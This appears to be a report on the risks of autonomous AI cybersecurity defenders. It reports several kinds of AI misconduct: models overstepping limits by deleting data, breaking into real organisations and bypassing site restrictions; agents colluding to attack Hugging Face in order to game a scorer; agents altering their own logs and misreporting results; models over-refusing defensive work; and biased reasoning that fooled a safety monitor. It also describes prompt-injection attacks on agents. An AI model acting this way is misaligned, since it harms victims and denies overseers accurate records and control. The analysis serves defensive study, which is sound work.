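An agent can also fail by refusing to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which American college students defend live systems against professional attackers. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off ways to attack a machine) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software.

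The models refused 12.2% of requests overall and none of the requests about reading logs. Refusals here include vague answers that left out the useful details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Newer models may behave quite differently.

The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as others. They also refused more often when a request said the work was authorized (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when it didn't). When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the same requests without the mention of authorization, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so a tendency to mention authorization mainly in suspicious-sounding requests can't fully explain the difference. This is a problem for autonomous defenders, because their standing instructions are likely to describe them as authorized security agents.

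A student who got a refusal could reword the question, try another model or do the job by hand, but an agent in the middle of a task may have no such fallback. If the model refuses a step that hardens a machine, the surrounding software might treat the refusal as an ordinary answer and report the whole task complete. The machine would stay exposed and nobody would know to check it. Campbell and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they tested only single requests, so its frequency is unknown. A company could reduce the risk by having separate software confirm that the machine's settings had changed.

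Attackers have less trouble with refusals because they can choose a model without strong safeguards. Defenders could do the same, but a model that refuses less would also be more useful to an intruder who took over the agent.

### How often planted text changes what an agent does

Barnes planted misleading text in the emails and logs that the agents had to read, and counted an attack as successful if an agent then used a detail that appeared only in that text. Depending on the model, obvious attacks succeeded 0% to 7% of the time, attacks written to fit the situation 15% to 25%, and more complicated attacks 0% to 10%. The small model that Barnes had trained did worse, with attacks succeeding 37.5% of the time overall.

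A 20% attack success rate is high for a security tool. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may find it harder, because they often can't see the agent's instructions or tell whether an attempt worked.

Barnes didn't test any defenses. Canale did, and found that false explanations in records attackers could write to led the model to close more alerts for real attacks, even when it was told to treat everything it read as untrusted. A fixed rule limiting which alerts the model could close recovered about a third of the lost detections, but attackers who adapted their text could still get past it.

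The full system, which sent the riskiest alerts to analysts before the model saw them, did better. An adaptive attacker targeted seven attacks and failed to get the model to close any of them. Seven is a small sample, though. Even if such attempts worked a quarter of the time, all seven would fail about 13% of the time. The result is encouraging mainly because the model had no power to close the most serious alerts, so the defense didn't depend on it recognizing planted text.

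### Whether people catch the mistakes

Many companies plan to deal with these errors by having a person approve the agent's proposals. Iranmanesh and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well that works. Two reviewers examined each AI-written patch that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which system had produced it. They rejected one of the 99 patches from the researchers' main system. Of the 98 they accepted, 22 then failed to block hidden exploits that the official fixes all block.

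The reviewers had instructions to look for lost features, weakened security and tampering with tests, not to search for new exploits. An administrator who approves an agent's patch is probably in a similar position, because the approval request shows that the patch works against the known exploit but doesn't identify the attack that would still succeed.

People can catch more if they have time and know what to look for. The experts who found 20 wrong patches among Claude Code's 53 had full records of the planted flaws. Their checking took about one person-week, while the AI that wrote the patches cost $120. Assuming a 40-hour week, they spent about 45 minutes per patch, the same as the average time the competing systems took to submit one. An organization that wants this level of review can't also expect its staff to approve patches in a minute or two.

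In the audit of ordinary bug fixes, the auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and couldn't decide whether 51 of them were correct. They judged 22 of the others to be wrong and 4 to be right.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) are studying how AI help affects people who repair software flaws. They expect people to work faster with AI but write less secure patches, partly because earlier studies found that people who used AI could write less secure code while feeling more confident in it. Their pilot, with eight PhD students and the small model gpt-4o-mini, didn't show this trade-off. Students took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without it, and 50% of their AI-assisted patches passed all the security tests, compared with 44% of the others. With only 16 submissions in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The researchers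 plan to include 60 freelance developers in the main study.

Supervision should get harder as the number of alarms grows. Canale simulated a company and assumed that its analysts could handle ten false alarms a day. When the company grew to ten times its size and the limit stayed the same, the share of attacks found within that limit fell by half. Canale didn't measure how tired or hurried people behave.

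None of these experiments varied how many recommendations a person had to approve or how quickly, so they can't show how approval rates change under pressure. A company could test this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into its analysts' normal work, with a safeguard to stop anyone from carrying them out, and comparing approval rates on busy and quiet shifts. If analysts approved nearly everything on busy shifts, their approval would add delay but little protection.

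### Whether a second agent is a reliable check

A second agent could check the first one's work at any hour and far more cheaply than a person. Asking the agent to check itself is simplest, but it isn't reliable. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), Claude Code had the highest success rate but reported that it had solved every challenge when it had failed two. In one, it stopped before testing its patch against all the known exploits. A group of agents using GPT-5 patched that flaw correctly, which suggests that a different model can sometimes catch what the first one misses.

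Asking a language model whether a bug report is valid is only a modest improvement on guessing. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, teams could judge 13 bug reports, 8 of which were valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgment got 9 and 10 right, while calling every report valid would have got 8 right. Teams that waited for a working exploit before calling a report valid made few mistakes, but they couldn't identify invalid reports.

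Iranmanesh and colleagues got better results by having one agent write a patch, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second agent try to break the patched program. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a way past a patch that had already stopped the original exploit, and the first agent then had to fix that as well. Compared with a single attempt at patching, this process raised the average share of hidden exploits blocked from 78.1% to 84.7%, and the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09.

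The method works because separate software runs each exploit and records whether it succeeds, so the result doesn't depend on either agent's opinion. The software also stops the patching agent from deleting the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program. A similar check is possible for some tasks on a live network, such as using a scanner to confirm that a flaw is gone. But no quick test can confirm that a server an agent wants to isolate is part of an attacker's path, so the second agent would be giving only its opinion.

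A checking agent can also fail without anyone noticing. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code sent each command to a second model for a safety check before running it. In their setup, the second model was unreachable, so each check timed out after about two minutes, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway. The agent's record didn't show that the checks had failed, and the researchers noticed only because the tests were running slowly. An agent with administrator rights would be safer if it refused a command when the check times out.

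## What incidents involving AI agents with access show

An AI agent's mistake on a live system can go unnoticed for months, and incidents are the best evidence of how long such mistakes take to find and how much harm they cause. Controlled tests are less useful for this because researchers already know where to look. Some incidents begin when an agent makes a mistake with access it is supposed to have. In others, an outsider misuses the agent, or the agent exceeds its authority to finish a task. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve coding assistants and models under test, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous defenders.

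### Mistakes with permitted access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told it to make no more changes and that it then deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He was working with the agent at the time, so he found out quickly. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

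Replit responded by taking away the agent's access. Lemkin's instruction had left the agent able to delete the data, so the data was safe only if the agent followed the instruction. The agent's false statement about recovery is also worrying, because someone who believed it might have given up on data that could be recovered.

An instruction can also fail because it leaves something out. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, 2026, the model opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and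 submitted an invented tip claiming to have seen someone nearby.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the harm was small. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. Police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An autonomous defender that works from a list of forbidden actions could likewise do something harmful that nobody thought to forbid.

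### The claim about hijacked security tools at 90 organizations

The best-known claim about misuse appears in OODA Loop's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, which reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools in 2025 and stole credentials and cryptocurrency. The claim would be alarming if it were accurate. All of the tools could read data, but none could rewrite a firewall rule, which the AI agents now on sale to security teams can do.

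The number comes from a February 2026 blog post in which CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that attackers had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations", with no mention of security tools. The post summarizes CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which describes what is almost certainly the same case, since the number and what was stolen match. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a system for building software, to a public code library. The attacker had written them to make AI assistants already on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, generate commands for the theft. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

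The hijacked tools were therefore general-purpose command-line assistants, not security tools. The figure of 90 counts customers that ran the attacker's code, so it may include some that had no AI assistant installed or lost nothing. CrowdStrike doesn't say how long the code ran before anyone noticed.

CrowdStrike also doesn't say what the assistants could change. Such assistants can often edit files and run commands with their user's permissions, so they probably had more than read access. OODA Loop may still be right about firewalls, because a programmer's account usually can't change the company's firewall.

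The case is weak evidence about confused deputies. The attacker's code was already running on the victim's machine and could probably read whatever the user could, so the assistant supplied commands but little or no new access. An attacker who took over an autonomous defender, by contrast, might gain administrator rights they didn't already have.

CrowdStrike's report does include one attack on an AI defender, in which attackers hid a prompt in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts suspicious messages. CrowdStrike describes such attempts as experiments that haven't worked consistently at scale. If this one worked, the harm would have been a dangerous email reaching someone's inbox. But planted text sometimes changed agents' behavior in Barnes's simulation, so attackers have good reason to keep trying.

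An outsider can also tamper with the tools an agent uses. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers published a copy of a connector that lets AI agents send email through the service Postmark. The copy forwarded users' emails to the attackers. An agent using it could have leaked messages while following its owner's instructions and staying within its permissions, so testing the agent's judgment would not have uncovered the problem.

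Misuse may be hard to spot even when an agent's activity is visible. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told Axios that intruders who use an employee's AI account are harder to detect because companies expect agents to work at odd hours (*AI accounts become the new attack surface*, 2026). A hijacked defender could be even harder to detect, since its normal job includes reading logs and isolating machines at night. Analysts also have more agent activity to sort through. A later CrowdStrike report (2026) found that signs of possible attack triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people.

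### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents exceeding their authority happened during a test at OpenAI. On July 8, 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards its products use to restrict hacking, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed in its notice about the incident.

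The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through it. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and agents reached its production systems.

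Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be used as the task required. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in July that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solution. A month later, METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

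The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would read their records to check how they got the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Agents joined the attack even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

Some agents also altered their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, some recorded commands differed from the ones that had run. The changes were small, but a security team investigating an AI defender's mistake would rely on the same kind of record.

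The attack began on July 11 and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR doesn't know. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. METR didn't investigate how OpenAI detected or handled this attack, or a later attack in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, so we can't tell from its investigation how quickly the company noticed.

METR's account has other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledges worrying that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

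After the attack, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that these would determine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root causes. OpenAI said it had paused some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

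### Anthropic's four break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

In each case the model had to find a hidden flag on a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. All four exercises came from the same outside partner, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's products have.

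| Model | What it did | Harm | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library for Python software | 15 real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
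| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access to that company's systems | Stopped once it recognized the target as real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorized access | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The earliest of the first three dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24. The two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't detected anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but wasn't discovered until August, because Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

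One system compromised in the Mythos 5 incident was a security company's automated scanner, which routinely installed new Python packages to check them for malware. It ran Claude's package, which leaked credentials that gave access to a live database. A scanner that runs suspicious software should not have held such credentials. The scanner wasn't an AI agent, as far as Anthropic's account shows, but an autonomous defender that examines suspicious files would also need to be kept separate from such credentials.

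Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had been working from a false description of its environment. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

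The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring because the model continued its attack most of the time when Anthropic reran that transcript from several points. A company that tested an agent once and saw it stop could easily mistake that for the agent's usual behavior.

The biased reasoning misled the AI monitor meant to catch it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, reports that when the monitor was tested on the Mythos 5 incident afterward, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results. This was only one monitor and one incident, but an analyst who reads an agent's explanation before approving its action could be misled in the same way.

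Commercial convenience may have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and accepting failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in tests of respecting boundaries, though within the range Anthropic had seen before, but employees found it "much more usable". Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Vendors of autonomous defenders could face a similar choice, since customers who buy an agent for its speed may dislike one that often stops to ask.

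Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review and later paused some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still did so often. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with about 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

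### Workarounds in ordinary tasks

In September Anthropic argued that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder examples from tasks unrelated to hacking. They include the false police tip and several cases in which Claude worked around a restriction on someone else's website.

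Bot Mutiny describes some incidents involving AI agents. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis. It couldn't reach the tool, so it exploited a flaw and ran commands on the server. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

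Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases still weaken its September argument, because nobody had asked the model to attack the university or the agency.

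At least one agent has done something similar outside a developer's tests and internal work. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had used an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated this as specification gaming, because the agent did what its user wanted in a way the user hadn't approved. The harm was trivial, but an agent that took a similar shortcut with authority over a company's servers could do much more damage.

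### How far these cases apply to defenders

The agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins had instructions to break into something, and their developers had switched off safeguards that customers would normally have. A deployed defender that patches software has different instructions, so a figure such as 82% can't be used to estimate how often it would cause harm.

Safeguards could also prevent many such incidents. Anthropic tested its products' protections on the three main break-ins and found that the classifiers that detect hacking would have blocked all three. The protection for Claude Code's automatic mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval, would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already knew about, so new incidents might be harder to catch.

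Autonomous defenders may not always have the full set of protections, though. Anthropic turns off the hacking classifiers during security tests because they flag too much. A defender that probes its own network for weaknesses, or checks whether an exploit still works after a patch, would probably trigger them too. Its vendor would then have a reason to ask for looser settings. With those settings, the agent would have security skills, network access and fewer safeguards, so its conditions would be closer to those of the break-ins than an ordinary office assistant's would be.

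A defender would also start with more access. Claude had to break into the victims' systems, which it did with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. An agent with administrator rights on every machine could delete records or copy a database without breaking in. It would only have to decide that doing so was part of its task, as Opus 4.7 did when it assumed the real company was part of the exercise.

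Patching and containment regularly create the conditions in which these agents misbehaved. A patch may fail to install because a setting is locked, or a machine may be unreachable because another team has restricted access to it. The right response is often to stop and report the problem. An agent that tries to get around the restriction might unlock the setting or use another account's credentials. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its four incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task, so an agent can cause this kind of harm without being hostile.

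The Hugging Face attack shows another risk, which arises only when many agents run together. Each agent had little access, but they shared a service and pooled what they learned. A managed service provider might run hundreds of defenders that share a log store or a software library. Checking each agent's permissions separately could miss what the agents can do together.

### Why failures of deployed defenders may stay out of sight

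In none of these incidents did a deployed autonomous defender damage the network it was protecting, which would be the most direct evidence of the risk. OODA Loop also wrote that attackers had not yet exploited security agents with write access at scale. The lack of public cases could mean that deployed defenders are safe, but there are other explanations.

Few agents have had the chance to fail badly, since most of the security teams in Darktrace's survey still required human approval. A short record without failures is also weak evidence that agents are safe. Even if 100 companies had each run an autonomous defender for a year without a serious failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3% a year, at 95% confidence.

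Good design could also explain the absence of public reports. A mistake that an administrator reverses in ten minutes may go unreported. Such mistakes almost certainly happen, because even at the precision that Microsoft reports for its automatic containment, some detections are false. They are missing from public reports either because they do little harm or because the companies affected don't publish them.

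Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents involving AI agents. A customer may not want to reveal a weakness, and a vendor may not want to lose sales. Even AI developers, which have disclosed some incidents in unusual detail, don't always do so unprompted. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

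Some failures may also go unnoticed. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept millions of transcripts and could pay to search them. A small company may keep only a list of its security agent's actions. If the agent wrongly closes an alert and an attacker gets in, the company may record an ordinary break-in and never learn of the agent's mistake.

Limited autonomy and non-disclosure seem the most likely explanations, because both have direct evidence. Good design probably helps too, but nobody outside the vendors can tell how much. Vendors could make this easier to judge by publishing how often customers reverse the agents' actions and how long each mistaken action stayed in effect.

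## What security agencies and researchers advise on access and approval

Companies have to decide how much access to give an AI defender before anyone has published reliable data on how often these systems fail, so many look to government security agencies for advice. Some of that advice seems contradictory, and some practitioners think that waiting for a person to approve an agent's actions now means losing to the attacker. These positions often concern different actions, so they conflict less than they appear to.

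### What the agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give the strictest advice. In guidance published on May 1, 2026, they tell organizations never to give an AI agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Taken literally, the advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks would exclude most autonomous defenders. An agent that sorts reported phishing emails reads private messages, and isolating a hospital server is not low-risk. But the agencies wrote the guidance for agents in any part of an organization, including procurement and customer support. They advise putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains. Delaying a defender can create a security risk, whereas delaying a procurement agent mostly reduces efficiency.

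In its notice about the guidance, CISA (2026) treats restricting an agent's access as a way to limit its autonomy, but a company can restrict one without the other. It could let an agent isolate laptops without approval but do nothing else, or give an agent administrator rights everywhere but require a person to approve each action. The rule against broad access prohibits the second arrangement, even with that approval.

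The Australian Signals Directorate takes a more favorable view of automation in its guidance on AI for cyber defense, written with Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies but no American one. It suggests that AI could run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at once during an attack, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible, but it also asks for human approval of any "state-changing" action. These rules are hard to reconcile for an action like isolating a laptop, which is easy to reverse but changes the laptop's state. A company could presumably satisfy both by approving a type of action in advance.

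The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, offers the strongest official support for automation in its advice on AI-enabled attacks. It recommends rapidly patching or mitigating flaws of every severity in internet-facing services, and doing so automatically where a bad patch poses little risk or is easy to roll back. It says boards should accept that these services will sometimes be briefly unavailable as a result. For incidents, it recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible".

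Neither recommendation requires an AI agent. An ordinary deployment program can install a software maker's patch on a public web server and remove it if the site stops working. When the centre suggests using AI, for example to help analyze logs, it says people should supervise it. A company could follow all of this advice without breaking the Five Eyes rules.

The advice conflicts on whether a language model may decide to isolate a critical server. The Australian centre's wording would allow this if someone had approved the action in advance and staff could undo it. Under the Five Eyes guidance, the task would be too risky for an agent.

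The agencies expect to allow more autonomy later. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, and advised increasing autonomy only as confidence and testing improve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped write the cautious Five Eyes guidance, is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would probe critical networks for weaknesses and defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the plan has no timeline.

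### The argument that approval takes too long

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Google Cloud's chief operating officer said that having a human in the loop was "just too slow" for many defenses against AI agents. He said a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). A cyber risk leader at the consulting firm PwC made a similar point about speed in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*. Google and PwC both sell security services, so they benefit if companies believe this.

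Badlani and Bansal, security practitioners at the software companies Figma and Webflow, describe the same problem in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*. They write that alerts arrive on time, but the response stalls while someone decides what to do. They cite a survey by the vendor Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them, almost 1,900, unaddressed. An approval request that joins such a queue could wait for hours or never get an answer.

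Other speakers at the conference took narrower positions. PayPal's head of security, Shaun Khalfan, said the company leaves people out of the process only when it is 100% certain that a threat is real. No detector is that reliable, but the policy is compatible with the Australian advice if the response can be reversed. Vodafone's head of security, Emma Smith, wants people "on the loop", overseeing the process without approving each step.

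Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the self-spreading WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that attacks were already fast before AI. He cites SQL Slammer, a program that doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds in 2003 and infected almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. He says defenders can stop even the fastest attacks without AI.

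Hutchins's examples support automating defenses, but they weaken the case for using AI agents to do it. Nobody could have approved responses for each machine fast enough to contain Slammer, but a firewall rule set in advance could block it. His argument is less convincing when an attacker's agents try a different route after each failure, because a fixed rule covers only the routes someone anticipated.

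Software can judge an alert faster than a person. In experiments by Canale, a language model typically took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert. An analyst could hardly read an alert and approve a response within 30 seconds, but one already on duty might manage it within five minutes, which is how long the fastest PaperCut attack took.

Removing human approval doesn't speed up the response much if detection takes most of the time. A company could let software contain the clearest cases while analysts review the rest.

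### Controls on an agent's access

The agencies and researchers recommend many of the same controls. The costs in speed below are rough estimates.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | The agent inherits an administrator's rights, or its actions appear under a person's name | Almost none after setup |
| Short-lived credentials | An attacker steals a key and uses it later | Usually seconds per request |
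| Permission check on every action | A permission is out of date, or the person giving the order lacks authority | Usually less than a second |
| Human approval of irreversible steps | The agent proposes something harmful that its permissions allow | Minutes to hours |
| Staged rollout | A fault reaches every machine, or the agent gets authority before it has proved reliable | Weeks or months before full use |
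| Logs that the agent can't change | Investigators can't establish what the agent did | Almost none |
| Tested ways to stop and undo | A mistake continues or spreads | None per action, but staff time for rehearsals |

Under the Five Eyes guidance, each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry of approved agents. Other systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. A separate identity makes it easier to limit an agent's permissions and trace its actions, but it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the permissions it has.

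With short-lived credentials, an agent might request the right to isolate one machine and lose that right ten minutes later. The British agency also recommends short-lived credentials in interim advice published on August 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency counts every key and logged-in session an agent holds as part of the damage the agent could do. But an agent that relies on short-lived credentials can't act if the service that issues them is down. An attacker might disable that service first, so a defending agent may need a small set of emergency permissions that work without it.

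The Five Eyes agencies use a hypothetical customer support agent to show why each action needs its own check. The agent's permissions are checked only when it starts, so an attacker who later takes over one of its components can use account functions that should have required a new check. The agencies recommend a central service that examines each request, including who is making it. Such a service would also have stopped the insider who asked the update agent to delete firewall logs. It wouldn't stop an agent from isolating the wrong server if the rules allow it to isolate servers.

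Approval is meant to catch such mistakes. The Five Eyes agencies want approval required for steps such as resetting a system or deleting important records, and want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. They also say the designers or operators should decide which steps need approval. An agent that could decide this might classify a risky step as routine.

Approval helps less when the person tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calculates the rate at which errors get past both a system and its checker as the system's error rate times the checker's miss rate, plus the covariance between their failures. The covariance is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases.

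Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action 10% of the time, and an analyst misses 20% of errors that a tester has planted independently. If the agent's and analyst's mistakes were unrelated, 2% of proposals would end in a wrong action. But the analyst may find the agent's explanations persuasive and miss 60% of its errors, in which case 6% would. Ghanem calls the ratio between these figures, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio. Showing analysts the evidence before the agent's recommendation could reduce this dependence, but each approval would take longer.

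Ghanem's framework has five levels of autonomy and is meant to identify where a system may run unsupervised. People still decide what the system should do, answer for the results and can halt it as a last resort. He would set the level by an action's consequences, how reversible and urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to manipulation by an attacker.

The Five Eyes agencies advise giving an agent more access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing both if it fails. A phased rollout delays the benefits of a defender but doesn't slow its response once it is in use. The agencies also advise running agents in isolated areas without permission to write to the log store. METR found altered command records in the attack on Hugging Face, which shows why a company shouldn't rely on records an agent can edit.

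Stopping an agent can take more than closing its program. The British advice includes having a way to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying model at once. The stop control also needs protection, because an attacker may want to use it to switch off the defender.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that can take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a login session, and must write a script to undo each one. Before acting, it tests the command on a simulated copy of the network. This could reveal that the command would isolate the only working server that translates internet names into addresses. The simulation adds some delay and may miss problems if the copy doesn't match the real network.

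A reversible action can still do lasting harm. Reconnecting a hospital server, for example, does not bring back the appointments that patients missed. Undoing a correct action too early is also dangerous. *BlueSTAR* (2026) gives the example of a stolen domain administrator account, for which blocking access is the only safe response that software can make by itself. The block has to last as long as the threat, or the attacker can use the stolen credential again. Meanwhile, the disruption from locking out legitimate administrators grows, and at some point a person has to take over and replace the credential.

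### SecODD and the limits of self-driving

Regulators of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as a highway in good weather. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts this idea to autonomous defenders. A company would define the permitted combinations of the systems an agent acts on, the times at which it acts, the sensitivity of the data involved, and the responses it uses.

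In their example, an agent is allowed to isolate a test machine during normal supervised operation. It cannot revoke every user's credentials, and it must return to only giving advice if it lacks current information about planned maintenance. The domain can also expand temporarily. If there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh proof that the agent's software is intact, the agent could be allowed to isolate a live server that is normally off limits.

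Kang and colleagues would keep the agent in one of four states at all times. It can advise, take reversible actions, take high-impact actions that someone has authorized in advance, or be halted with its authority reduced to a minimum. They also want companies to support any claim of human oversight by measuring the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. Companies would estimate this probability from records of how quickly staff respond and whether the override works.

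After an incident, they would score the responsibility of the company using the agent as

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + β × (1 − the probability of a timely override) + γ × (1 if the company failed a required safeguard).

If all three weights were 1 and no safeguard had failed, an action outside the domain with a 90% chance of a timely override would score 1.1, while an action inside the domain with a 20% chance would score 0.8. Kang and colleagues leave the weights to policymakers, and the score doesn't determine damages.

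Kang and colleagues call the required safeguards a Mitigation Safe Harbor. A company must declare the domain, provide for human review, have the agent independently tested, keep tamper-evident logs, install safety updates on time, rehearse overrides and rollbacks, and report incidents. The safe harbor is a way to organize evidence that the company took proper care, though a court or regulator might not accept that evidence. Kang and colleagues state that it offers no automatic legal immunity, whereas a safe harbor in law usually protects those who meet its conditions from liability.

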